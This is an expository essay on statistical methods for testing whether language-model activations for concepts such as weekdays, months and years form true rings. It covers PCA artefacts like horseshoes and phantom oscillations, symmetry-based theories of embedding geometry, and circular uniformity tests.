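# Statistical tests for circular and periodic features in neural network activations

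## What it means to call a representation circular

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. This list is the token's activation, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers have found that the points for some concepts form recognisable shapes. In the best-known examples, found in several models, the activations for the days of the week appear to lie around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday, and those for the months appear to do the same.

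The search for a circular representation usually starts with labels. A label is the known value of the concept in an input, so the label of "On Monday, she missed her train" is Monday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) wrote 20 sentences of this kind, filled each with all seven days, and averaged the activations for each day to get its class mean. Averaging hides scatter. In ordinary web text, they found that the activations for a single day spread around their mean by about 0.65 of the circle's radius, while the means of neighbouring days are only 0.90 of a radius apart. Much of that spread comes from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. Even so, the activations for different days can overlap when their means look well separated on a plot.

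Nobody can draw a thousand-dimensional space, so most published circles are plots made with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. Each direction is a principal component, and a plot of two of them projects the points onto a plane. The ranking of the components depends on how one measures length and angle, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out. Stretching the space along one axis turns a circle into an ellipse, which may appear on different components. People therefore usually use "circular" to mean a closed loop with its points in the right order, and perfect roundness matters less.

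Interest in these circles began with much smaller networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, plotted the first two principal components of such a network's learned vectors for its input numbers, and saw structure emerge just as the network began to solve sums outside its training set. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer trained to add modulo 113 turns each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies and adds by rotating around a circle. They described the periodic patterns themselves as "suggestive evidence" and relied more on the weights and on experiments in which deleting the key frequencies reduced performance to chance.

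### One direction or two

The weekday circle became controversial because of an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues, in which neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. On that view, "is about Paris" would be one direction, and a larger component along it would mean the input is more strongly about Paris. The survey separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The weak version is hard to refute with any evidence, but the survey lists the weekday and month circles among the counterexamples to the strong version.

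Whether a circle is a counterexample to linearity depends on what "linear" means. If we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put day k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), each coordinate is a position along a straight direction, and the seven points lie in a flat plane, which is as linear as a line. But one direction is not enough to represent the circle. Along the direction through Monday, Tuesday has the same value as Sunday. Turning that direction about 13 degrees towards Tuesday gives all seven days different values, but their order from highest to lowest is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. No direction gives calendar order, because the values fall along one side of the circle and rise along the other.

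Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported the weekday and month circles in two language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and the title drew this objection. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), admitted that his team's definition had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah thought the linear behaviour was much more important, because most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features but would have to go "back to the drawing board" if linearity failed.

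Engels and colleagues narrowed their claim in two steps. In a revised version, they kept the title but split the hypothesis into two parts, that representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that a model's state is a sparse sum of them, and disputed only the first. They conceded in a footnote that their features are linear in the sense of lying in a low-dimensional linear subspace. For the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they also changed the title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which seems like the right claim.

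It is still debatable whether a circle is one two-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional features arranged in a ring. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and rebuild lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. Each month was a separate yes-or-no feature with its own direction, but the twelve directions formed a circle because January appears in the same passages as February and December more often than with August. PCA on the word lists alone also gave a circle. Prieto and colleagues call features like these months "presence-coding". A network that does modular addition can produce the same plot, but it computes with the sine and cosine, and those two quantities are themselves the features ("value-coding").

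*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) similarly argues that a circle in a PCA plot does not contradict a theory built from one-dimensional features, though the theory then implies that such features should suffice to reconstruct the circle. Either account still has to explain why the days of the week are in order. As Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out, this order is more interesting than the fact that the days resemble one another or share a subspace, which is not very surprising.

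### Four shapes for the same seven days

A circle is one of several shapes that a model's representations of the seven weekdays could plausibly form. The days could lie on a straight line from Monday to Sunday, as if the model tracked how much of the week had passed. If that line bends, it becomes an open arc, with Sunday closer to Monday but still separated from it by a wide gap. If the gap closes, the arc becomes a ring. The days could also form seven separate clusters, equally far from one another and in no order. Seven equidistant points need six dimensions, so any two-dimensional plot of them distorts the distances.

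Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn shapes like these into rules for the distance between any two labels, then measure how well a linear projection of the activations can match each rule on data held back from the fit. For seven evenly spaced days, with the distance from Monday to Tuesday set to 1 and the open arc taken as half a circle, the rules give these distances:

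| Shape | Monday–Tuesday | Monday–Thursday | Monday–Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Open arc | 1 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Ring | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Equidistant clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The distance from Monday to Sunday distinguishes the ring from the line and the arc, but not from the clusters. Distinguishing the ring from the clusters requires the distance between two days on opposite sides of the week, such as Monday and Thursday.

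Real activations fit none of these exactly. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured angles of 44 to 60 degrees at the centre of the circle between consecutive weekdays. In a regular heptagon, each angle would be 51.4 degrees. An open arc would have one gap much wider than the rest, so the weekdays appear to form a closed loop, at least in that plane.

The shape can also change with the question. Tiblias and colleagues gave a smaller Llama model sentences that linked three people to three dates, followed by a question. A circle of dates best fit the activations at the end of the prompt when the question was who came first, but equidistant clusters fit best when the question was who was born in spring. So the claim "months are circular in this model" is incomplete. Lee and colleagues argue that any claim about linear representation needs to specify the model, the place in the model,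 the definition of the feature and the dataset, and the same surely applies to claims about circles.

### Five claims behind one plot

A PCA plot with seven days around a loop tempts people to conclude several things at once. At least five claims are in play, and different methods bear on each:

- Activations vary periodically with the label. Fourier spectra, which split a sequence into waves, address this.
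- A linear map can read the label's angle from an activation. Researchers train circular probes to find out.
- The points close into a loop, with the last label next to the first. Circular statistics, persistent homology (which detects holes in a cloud of points) and direct comparison of rival shapes all bear on closure.
- Activations occupy the space between labels. The evidence has to come from inputs with intermediate meanings, or from a large sample of natural text.
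- The network uses the angle to compute its output. Only interventions, which alter the activation during a run and watch the result, test this directly.

None of these properties guarantees the next. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, show that a representation can have a strong periodic signal that a linear classifier cannot read. They computed the spectrum of the vectors that networks learn for the numbers 0 to 999, taken in order. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear classifier predicted a number's last digit no better than chance from the LSTM's vectors, while it scored 85 on the transformer's, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The LSTM's mean vectors for the ten digits differed, which is enough to produce a peak, but the scatter around those means was much larger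 than the differences between them.

A readable angle, in turn, does not imply a loop. The seven equidistant clusters, for example, have no order. Because their centers span six dimensions, a linear map plus a constant can send them to any seven targets, including a heptagon in calendar order or one in alphabetical order. If the clusters are tight, a probe for the angle will succeed with either order, so its success with calendar order is not evidence of how the activations were arranged.

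A loop of class means also doesn't show that anything lies between them. Olah suggested testing whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) treats the weekday ring as a continuous path, whereas Gupta and colleagues find seven separate states with little in between. A model may also represent values in a ring without using the ring to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle but computes "six months after August" by ordinary base-10 addition.

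### What a shuffle can rule out

Most of the methods above produce a number that means little until we compare it with what we would expect under a null hypothesis, which is a less interesting explanation of the data. For the weekdays, a simple null hypothesis is that the positions of the seven class means are unrelated to the names of the days.

To test whether the days lie around a ring in order, researchers can measure the closed tour that visits the seven means from Monday through Sunday and returns to Monday. This tour is short if the days are in order and zigzags if they are jumbled. They then run a permutation test, measuring the tour again for every possible shuffle of the seven names among the seven points. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose tour is at least as short as the real one. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, but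 the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

The seven days of the week can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but the length of a loop through them doesn't depend on the starting day or direction, which leaves 360 distinct loops. Gupta and colleagues report that calendar order gave the shortest loop for every ring they fitted. They used this to check their curves, not as a significance test, but it can serve as one. If each loop were equally likely to be the shortest, the p-value for one ring would be 1/360, or about 0.003. This figure holds only for a single test chosen in advance. Someone who tried 32 layers and reported the best would, if the layers were independent, find by chance that calendar order was shortest in at least one layer about 8 or 9 percent of the time.

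Statistical power is the chance that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. Here, power depends heavily on the number of labels. Four seasons have only three distinct circular orderings, so the p-value can never drop below 1/3, and the test has no power even if the seasons form a perfect ring. Twelve months have almost 20 million. A null result from a handful of labels is therefore very weak evidence against a circle. More sentences per label also increase power, because they make the class means less noisy.

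Days arranged on an arc or a straight line can also give a small p-value. On the half-circle arc from the table, calendar order is again the shortest closed tour, because it runs along the arc and jumps back across the gap. On a straight line, calendar order ties with 15 other tours for shortest, which gives p = 16/360, or 0.044. Shuffling the names destroys all order, so it can only rule out unordered clusters. To rule out the line and the arc, the null data must keep the days in order and leave the two ends of the week apart.

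## How PCA draws waves, arcs and loops from ordered data

The natural comparison for a supposed ring is ordered data with two separate ends, and PCA plots of such data are easy to mistake for a ring. The components can be smooth waves even when nothing in the data repeats, and plotting two of them against each other can produce an arch or a closed loop. Archaeologists, ecologists, geneticists and neuroscientists have all encountered this effect, and the linear algebra that explains it is much the same in each field.

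### Why the components are waves

PCA first centres the class means of n labels by subtracting their overall average. The resulting plot depends only on an n-by-n table of similarities, in which the entry for two labels is the inner product of their centred means (the sum of the products of their values on each dimension). An eigenvector of this table is a list of n numbers, one per label, that multiplication by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the labels' positions on the first principal component, and the next one gives their positions on the second. Each eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along its component.

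Now suppose the labels form a ring, as the days of the week do, and similarity depends only on how many places apart two labels are. Monday is then as similar to Tuesday as Sunday is to Monday. Each row of the table is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a table is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves. To see why, multiply the table by the wave whose value at label t is cos(2πkt/n). The result at t is a weighted sum of the wave's values, in which the values at t + d and t − d have equal weights for every distance d. Because cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b, each such pair adds up to a multiple of the wave's value at t, and the multiple is the same for every t. Multiplying by the table therefore only rescales the wave, which makes the wave an eigenvector.

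If neighbours are very similar and similarity fades with distance, slow waves usually have the largest eigenvalues because they give neighbours nearly the same value. PCA therefore tends to order the waves from slow to fast.

In an open order, the table lacks the entries that link the two ends. A label in the middle still has neighbours on both sides, so the argument holds there and fails only near the ends. The eigenvectors are still waves, or close to it, but they no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles over the sequence. The slowest one makes roughly half a cycle, from a high at one end to a low at the other.

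### A random walk drawn as an arch and as a loop

In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out an example with no periodicity. To understand PCA plots of a network's weights during training, they compared them with a random walk, which adds a random vector with mean zero at each of n steps. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, any two steps are almost exactly perpendicular. If each step has length 1, the squared distance between two points on the walk is therefore almost exactly the number of steps between them, so the walk never comes back towards its start.

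For this walk, the table of similarities is the inverse of a much simpler table, apart from the overall average, which centring removes. Multiplying by the simpler table doubles each value and subtracts its two neighbours, except at the ends. The same identity as before shows that this multiplies cos(πkt/n) by 2(1 − cos(πk/n)). The walk's eigenvalue is the reciprocal of that factor, and is close to n²/(π²k²) when k is small and n is large. The variance of component k is therefore roughly proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, component k explains about 6/(π²k²) of the total variance. The first three components explain about 61, 15 and 7 percent, and the first twelve together explain 95 percent.

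Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived the formula by treating the table as circulant for very long walks. They note that the circulant version exactly describes a *closed* walk, but the half-cycles in their result are correct for an open one. If t counts from half a step before the first point, the cosines are exact for any number of points, provided the steps are perpendicular. Their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions also closely matched the predicted curves.

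If θ = πt/n, which runs from 0 to π along the walk, the first component is proportional to cos θ and the second to cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, and the plot is a parabolic arch. The second component has about half the spread of the first, so the arch is about twice as wide as it is high.

A plot of the second component against the third is more misleading. With both axes scaled to run from −1 to 1, the curve (cos 2θ, cos 3θ) passes through (½, 0) at θ = π/6 and again at θ = 5π/6, forming a closed loop in between. The loop contains the middle two thirds of the sequence, and the first and last sixths form two short tails. The two points that coincide in this plot are far apart in the full space, because the first component is at +0.87 of its maximum for one and −0.87 for the other. Curves like this, traced by a point that oscillates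 at one frequency horizontally and another vertically, are called Lissajous curves.

With only seven labels, even the tails are hard to see. If the days from Monday to Sunday were seven successive points on such a walk, their order around the plot of the second and third components would be Monday, Saturday, Friday, Thursday, Wednesday, Tuesday, Sunday, which is reverse calendar order with Monday and Sunday swapped. Tuesday and Saturday would lie closer to the centre than the other days, but someone who expected a ring could easily attribute that to noise.

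### Horseshoes and phantom oscillations

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, trace the discovery of the arch to D. Kendall's 1970 work on ordering archaeological finds. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect. Ecologists see it when the species at a set of sites change gradually along a gradient, as in one Belgian survey where positions along the arch closely followed altitude.

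"Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods" uses votes from the 2005 United States House of Representatives as an example. It takes the 401 members who voted on at least 90 percent of 669 roll calls and measures how often each pair disagreed. It then applies multidimensional scaling, which looks for points whose distances match a given table. This method gives the same picture as PCA when the distances in the table are straight-line distances. The result was two horseshoes, one for each party.

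To explain them, Diaconis and colleagues supposed that legislators are evenly spaced on a line from left to right. If one knew every distance d on this line exactly, scaling would simply return the line. But distances between very different legislators are hard to measure, so they replaced d with 1 − exp(−d), which is close to d for near neighbours and levels off for distant ones. In the limit of many legislators, a component becomes a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 that satisfies

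λ f(x) = ½ ∫ exp(−|x − y|) f(y) dy + a constant.

Differentiating twice removes the integral and leaves f″ equal to a negative multiple of f, plus a constant. The solutions are sines and cosines. The leading one makes roughly half a cycle and the next roughly a full cycle, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe again.

PCA draws these shapes from ordered data only if similarity fades or levels off with distance. Points on a perfectly straight line are ordered too, but they have only one component. Activations seem likely to meet this condition, because it is useful for a model to represent 1950 much like 1951, but less useful to keep 1750 measurably further from 1950 than 1800 is.

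Neuroscientists usually call the same waves "phantom oscillations", after the title of a 2023 paper by Shinn. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that Shinn got oscillating components from signals that were merely smooth in time or space, or that had the same shape but started at slightly different times. They also warn that very different datasets can have similar components, because many signals share the same slow waves. A wave-shaped component is therefore weak evidence about what produced it.

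*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* derives the effect of time shifts in an appendix. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped curve z(t), multiplied by its own constant. The data then have one dimension. If neuron i instead responds early by a small time τᵢ, its curve becomes approximately z(t) + τᵢz′(t), where z′ is the slope of z, so the data gain a second dimension. Larger shifts bring in the second derivative. The slope of a bell goes up and then down, and its second derivative has three humps, so the curve and its two derivatives look like the start of a series of waves. The paper uses this to explain why some components in a memory experiment are probably artefacts of pooling neurons from different recording sessions.

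A language model has no recording sessions, and all its activations for a token come from the same run. But its neurons could still respond most strongly to slightly different numbers or years. These shifts would be a property of the model, and PCA would produce the same series of waves from them.

### How a ring differs

Any cosine wave that fits around a ring has a partner sine wave of the same frequency, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. No position on the ring is special, so the two waves must have the same variance. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems with translational invariance* (Park, 2024) derives this for physical systems on a grid whose edges join up. With enough samples, the principal components are Fourier modes (sines and cosines that fit the grid exactly), and the variance of each is the average strength of that mode in the data.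 Each dimension of a model's activations acts like one of Park's samples, with seven values, one for each day of the week, arranged in a ring.

The difference shows up clearly if we compare a random walk through seven days with a random walk that has to return to its starting point. These are the shares of variance, calculated from the formula above and its closed counterpart, in which πk/n becomes 2πk/n:

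| Component | Open walk | Closed walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 33% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 8% | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 7% |
| 6 | 3% | 7% |

PCA on seven labels arranged in a ring gives three pairs of components. With twelve labels, such as the months, it gives five pairs and one unpaired component that alternates between high and low from one month to the next.

Checking for equal variances is useful, but in real data noise always makes one estimate larger than the other, and PCA lists the larger one first. A ring can also be stretched. If a model distinguishes weekdays from weekends, as one would expect, that contrast adds variance mostly along one axis of the ring. If the first component has 1.9 times the variance of the second, the data could form a closed ring squashed into an ellipse 1.4 times as long as it is wide. They could equally be seven days evenly spaced along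 two thirds of a circle, with a gap between Sunday and Monday three times as wide as the others. The check also doesn't rule out seven equidistant clusters, because their six components all have the same variance and any two of them would pass.

Another check is whether the ends meet, which is best measured in the full activation space because two points can coincide in a plane and be far apart outside it. On the open walk, Sunday is √6 (about 2.4) times as far from Monday as Tuesday is. For twelve months, December is about 3.3 times as far from January as February is. On a ring, both ratios should be about 1. Noise biases this check towards the ring, because errors in the class means add about the same amount to every squared distance and so push all the ratios towards 1. Averaging over more sentences reduces the bias.

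The higher components also help distinguish a ring from an open sequence. On a ring, every component returns to its starting value after a full circuit, so the next pair after the circle goes round twice. In an open sequence, the odd-numbered components put the two ends at opposite extremes. The third, for example, makes one and a half cycles, which no component on a ring can do. However, these higher components are small, and seven days give only six components in total. A ring that lies flat in a single plane has no higher harmonics to inspect.

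For long sequences, changing the range of labels is a more powerful check. The waves in an open order stretch or shrink to fit the chosen range, so if PCA produces an arch for the years 1900 to 1999, it should produce another complete arch for 1900 to 1949 alone. A real period stays the same length when the range changes. The week has only seven days and can't be extended, so a formal comparison between the ring and the alternatives has to use the distances between those seven days.

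### Why months close and years do not

The same algebra may explain why circles appear in language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts with word embeddings, an older and simpler technique that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Earlier work had shown that word2vec, the best-known embedding method, approximately finds the leading eigenvectors of a table of word co-occurrences, so training an embedding is rather like running PCA on that table. The entry for two words is zero if they appear near each other as often as expected by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

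Karkada and colleagues then assumed that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, a property they call translation symmetry. January and February would co-occur about as often as November and December. This makes the table circulant, so the months must lie on circles, with a cosine and a sine of equal size for each frequency. Years have the same symmetry but don't wrap around, because 1700 does not follow 2020. For years, the theory predicts an open curve and waves whose frequencies aren't whole numbers.

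They also predicted the sizes of the waves. In Wikipedia, the excess co-occurrence of two months, or of two years, fades roughly exponentially with the time between them. A wave of frequency k then has variance proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²), where σ measures how slowly the co-occurrence fades. For large σ, the variance is roughly proportional to 1/k², as in the random walk. The slowest waves have the most variance, so a plot of the top two components shows a circle for months and an arch for years. Faster waves appear in three dimensions as "ripples" or, for months, as a saddle shape.

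The predictions fit well. Embeddings built from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, both gave a ring of months and an open, rippled curve for the years 1700 to 2020. May is out of place in the word embeddings because "may" is also a verb, so it was excluded from the choice of axes. It was also out of place in Gemma's activations when the prompt was the bare word, but the distortion faded when the prompt began "The month of the year is". The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many Wikipedia articles.

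Surprisingly, the ring of months doesn't depend on months appearing together. The abstract describes the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but Karkada and colleagues instead edited the co-occurrence table. They set the entry for every pair of months to the value expected by chance, then computed the embeddings directly from the table without running word2vec. With 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

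They attribute this to the effect of the time of year on thousands of other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The eigenvalues for season grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects them. To test this, they computed embeddings from a table with just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without any information about pairs of months. This recovered the order of the months, but replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

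Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the analysis of the months of the year on a much smaller, 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The first four eigenvalues fell into two approximate pairs, as expected for a ring. Replacing each pair of months' co-occurrence with the average for all pairs equally far apart in the year explained 87 percent of the variation. The cosine between each month's position and the position predicted by the theory, which is 1 when the directions match perfectly, averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months.

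That last comparison is weaker evidence of a closed loop than it seems. The formulas for the open walk imply that twelve points that never return to their start would score about 0.9 on a similar comparison with a ring, because an arch and a circle differ only near the ends. The paired eigenvalues and the averages by interval are better evidence that the months form a closed loop, since both depend on December and January being related like other adjacent months.

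### Other symmetries

Storan and colleagues went on to generalise the theory. A ring is what results when the statistics stay the same under a shift round a cycle. Other families of words have other symmetries, and the theory says that each symmetry determines its own set of basic patterns, of which sines and cosines are the simplest example. (In mathematical terms, the coordinates come from the irreducible representations of the symmetry group.)

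For instance, moving every chord in Bach's 371 chorales up by the same interval, or swapping major and minor chords by inversion, barely changes which chords appear together. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of 12 major chords and one of 12 minor chords, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The embeddings matched this prediction with a cosine of 0.98. The average activations in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, matched it with a cosine of 0.91.

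Stars and constellations have the symmetry of a sphere. Other researchers had reported that language models represent 188 of them on a sphere that reflects their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues found that this sphere is only the slowest-varying part of the pattern. In five of seven models, the next components were faster waves over the sphere's surface, in the order the theory predicts. These waves are overtones of the sphere, like those of the ring of months.

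These results support the general idea, but the proofs apply only to word embeddings. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that extending the proofs to language model activations depends on an empirical assumption. The theory also covers only families of words whose statistics have a symmetry, and the researchers chose months, chords and stars because the statistics of those words demonstrably have one.

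### The circle of twentieth-century years

Engels and colleagues, whose weekday and month circles started much of this discussion, also presented the years of the twentieth century as a circle in GPT-2, an early language model. Weekdays and months repeat, but the years of a century don't in any comparable sense, so nothing makes 1999 a neighbour of 1900.

An open curve is the more likely explanation. It would give an arch on the first two components and a loop on the second and third, with the curve crossing itself at about 1917 and 1983. Karkada and colleagues report that their curve of years had much the same shape whichever start and end years they chose. We would expect this if the waves stretch to fit the data, whereas a fixed period of 100 years would make the shape change with the range.

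The digits in years create some real periodicity. Gemma tokenizes numbers one digit at a time, and Karkada and colleagues found that it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly because they end in the same digits. A model that also represented "99" and "00" as neighbours could have a true ring of years, but that would need separate evidence. The simplest test would be to compare how far 1999 and 1950 are from 1900, using all the dimensions of the activations. 1999 would be much closer than 1950 on a ring but at least as far away on an open curve, though perhaps only slightly farther if the similarities have levelled off by then.

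### Are the waves artefacts?

"Artefact" and "phantom" are arguably the wrong words for these shapes. PCA only rotates the data and drops some dimensions, so it cannot bend a straight line. The random walk itself changes direction at every step, and the arch is an accurate projection of it. Karkada and colleagues treat the waves as real features of the representation with practical consequences. They prove that a linear map can recover a word's position in the order from its slow waves, and that adding faster waves makes the estimate more precise. They confirmed this for the years 1900 to 2020.

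I think the objection is right about the geometry and compatible with the warnings. The waves are real coordinates of real points, but it's a mistake to infer from oscillating components that the concept is cyclic, or from a loop in a plot that the ends meet. Misaligned recordings are different because their extra dimensions come from how the experimenters collected the data.

Even a closed ring may come from the text or the task. Prieto and colleagues used a small network to compress lists of words, and found that its circle of months depends on how tightly the network has to compress. They first tried artificial data with twelve features in a cycle. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, much as PCA would. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others, so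 the circle disappeared. The months from Wikipedia also became almost perpendicular as the network grew, while the Roman numerals from I to X kept an ordered arrangement.

Correlations in the data can't explain the circle in a network trained on modular addition, because each pair of numbers appears only once, so no two numbers occur together more often than any others. Prieto and colleagues kept only the sine and cosine directions in such a network's embedding and replaced the rest, over 90 percent of its dimensions, with its average. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 94 percent. When they removed just the sine and cosine directions, it fell to 3 percent. Telling the two kinds of circle apart therefore requires evidence about the training data and the computation.

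In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) explicitly checked for phantom oscillations, which few interpretability papers do. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons, and found that the learned vectors for these numbers formed a helix on the first three components. They knew that ordered data can produce such patterns, and cited studies that found oscillating components in data without oscillations, including the random-walk paper and Novembre and Stephens's *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008).

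They gave two reasons to think their components were meaningful. One was that the network still predicted well when they kept only a few components and set the rest to zero. This shows that the leading components carry useful information, but so would the leading components of an open, smooth curve, which hold most of its variance and preserve its order. The result therefore doesn't help decide whether the helix is more than an open curve. PCA turns the open walk into a single turn of a helix, with the first component as the axis and the second and third forming the loop around it. Several turns of similar width would be harder to explain this way, because a fast wave would need more variance than the slower ones.

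Their other reason was that the plots had more structure than noise would produce, including a clear split between even and odd numbers. This is better evidence, at least for the split. PCA ranks slow waves first in smooth data, and the even-odd split is the fastest wave possible because it reverses with every step, so smoothness alone would rank it last. The split also matches the physics, since protons and neutrons tend to form pairs. But even if the split is real, the helix could still be a by-product of order. Kitouni and colleagues didn't report a comparison with simulated ordered data, which would have addressed this directly.

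The best evidence for the helix comes from another experiment in their paper, in which they trained networks on one property at a time. The helix appeared only when that property was binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together. Networks trained on many of the other properties also showed some numerical order, but no helix. If order were enough to produce a helix, those networks should have had one too.

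## Circular statistics: testing angles and radii

A plot of two principal components gives each activation two coordinates. If we measure these from the centre of the plot, we can convert them into an angle, the activation's direction from the centre, and a radius, its distance from the centre. If the activations for weekdays form a ring, the angle should follow the day and the radius should stay roughly constant.

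Scientists developed circular statistics for data such as the headings of migrating birds and the times of day when animals are active. The standard textbook is *Directional Statistics* by Mardia and Jupp (2009). Its methods apply to activations too, but the best-known ones don't test whether points form a ring.

### Mean direction and the Rayleigh test

Ordinary averages fail for angles because 359° and 1° are neighbours. Berens (2009), in *CircStat*, gives the example of 10°, 30° and 350°, whose arithmetic mean is 130° although all three are near 0°. Circular statistics instead treats each angle θ as an arrow of length 1 and averages the arrows:

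C = (1/n) Σ cos θᵢ,  S = (1/n) Σ sin θᵢ,  R = √(C² + S²).

The average arrow points in the mean direction, which is 10° in this example. Its length R, called the mean resultant length, is 1 if all the angles are identical. Angles of 150°, 180° and 210° give R = 0.91, while 60°, 180° and 300° cancel out and give R = 0, which leaves the mean direction undefined. Gupta and colleagues used a circular mean to average the clock times that Llama-3.1-8B predicted for events, so that 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. average to midnight rather than noon.

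The Rayleigh test uses R to test the null hypothesis that all directions are equally likely. If that is true and the n angles are independent, C and S are each roughly normal with variance 1/(2n). It follows that 2nR² has approximately a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose tail is a simple exponential, so

p ≈ exp(−nR²).

For 84 activations with R = 0.2, nR² is 3.36 and p is about 0.035. We would reject uniformity at the 0.05 level and conclude that the activations tend to lie on one side of the plane.

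With large samples, even a tiny R is significant. Gupta and colleagues analysed 32,799 excerpts of web text, and with that many angles an R of 0.01 would be significant. Even if the activations formed a perfect ring, R would reach that value if Friday's share of the excerpts were one percentage point above an even share.

### Other tests of uniformity

The Rayleigh test is the most powerful test when the angles have a single peak shaped like a von Mises distribution, the circular counterpart of the bell curve. But it uses only the first harmonic, or one cycle around the circle, as Reverbel (2026) explains in *Addressing parity blindness of data-driven Sobolev tests on the hypersphere*. Two equal clusters on opposite sides of the circle cancel out, so the test can't detect them, however tight they are.

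Four other tests are less dependent on a single peak:

- **Kuiper's test** sorts the angles and compares the share of them up to each point with the share expected under uniformity. It adds the largest excess to the largest shortfall, so the choice of 0° doesn't matter.
- **Watson's test** makes the same comparison but averages the squared differences, after subtracting the mean difference.
- **Rao's spacing test** adds up how much the gaps between neighbouring angles differ from 360°/n. Its users relied on printed tables until *Accurate and Efficient Approximation of the Null Distribution of Rao's Spacing Test* (2026) provided a way to calculate p-values.
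- **The Hermans–Rasson test** scores every pair of angles. Two identical angles score 3.41, two opposite ones 0.27, and two at right angles −1.05, so the total is high when the angles form one cluster or two opposite clusters. The p-value comes from simulation. If Q of 9,999 sets of random angles score at least as high as the data, then p = (Q + 1)/10,000.

*Circular data in biology* (Landler, Ruxton and Malkemper, 2018) compared these tests on 10,000 simulated samples from each of many distributions. With one peak and no predicted direction, no test was substantially better than Rayleigh's, and Rao's was usually the weakest. With two equal peaks on opposite sides, Rayleigh's test performed badly and the Hermans–Rasson test did well. A follow-up, *The Hermans–Rasson test as a powerful alternative to the Rayleigh test* (2019), found that the Hermans–Rasson test was also nearly as good as Rayleigh's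 on single peaks, and recommended it for routine use. But with three or four evenly spaced peaks, even 60 angles were rarely enough for any test to detect them.

Seven evenly spaced peaks are harder still. Suppose we have 84 activations, with 12 lying exactly at each of seven evenly spaced angles. Large-sample formulas give approximately these p-values:

| Test | Best at detecting | p-value for seven exact clusters |
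|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh | One broad cluster | 1 |
| Kuiper | One cluster, or several uneven ones | 0.35 |
| Hermans–Rasson | One cluster, or two opposite ones | 0.14 |
| Watson | One cluster, or several uneven ones | 0.12 |
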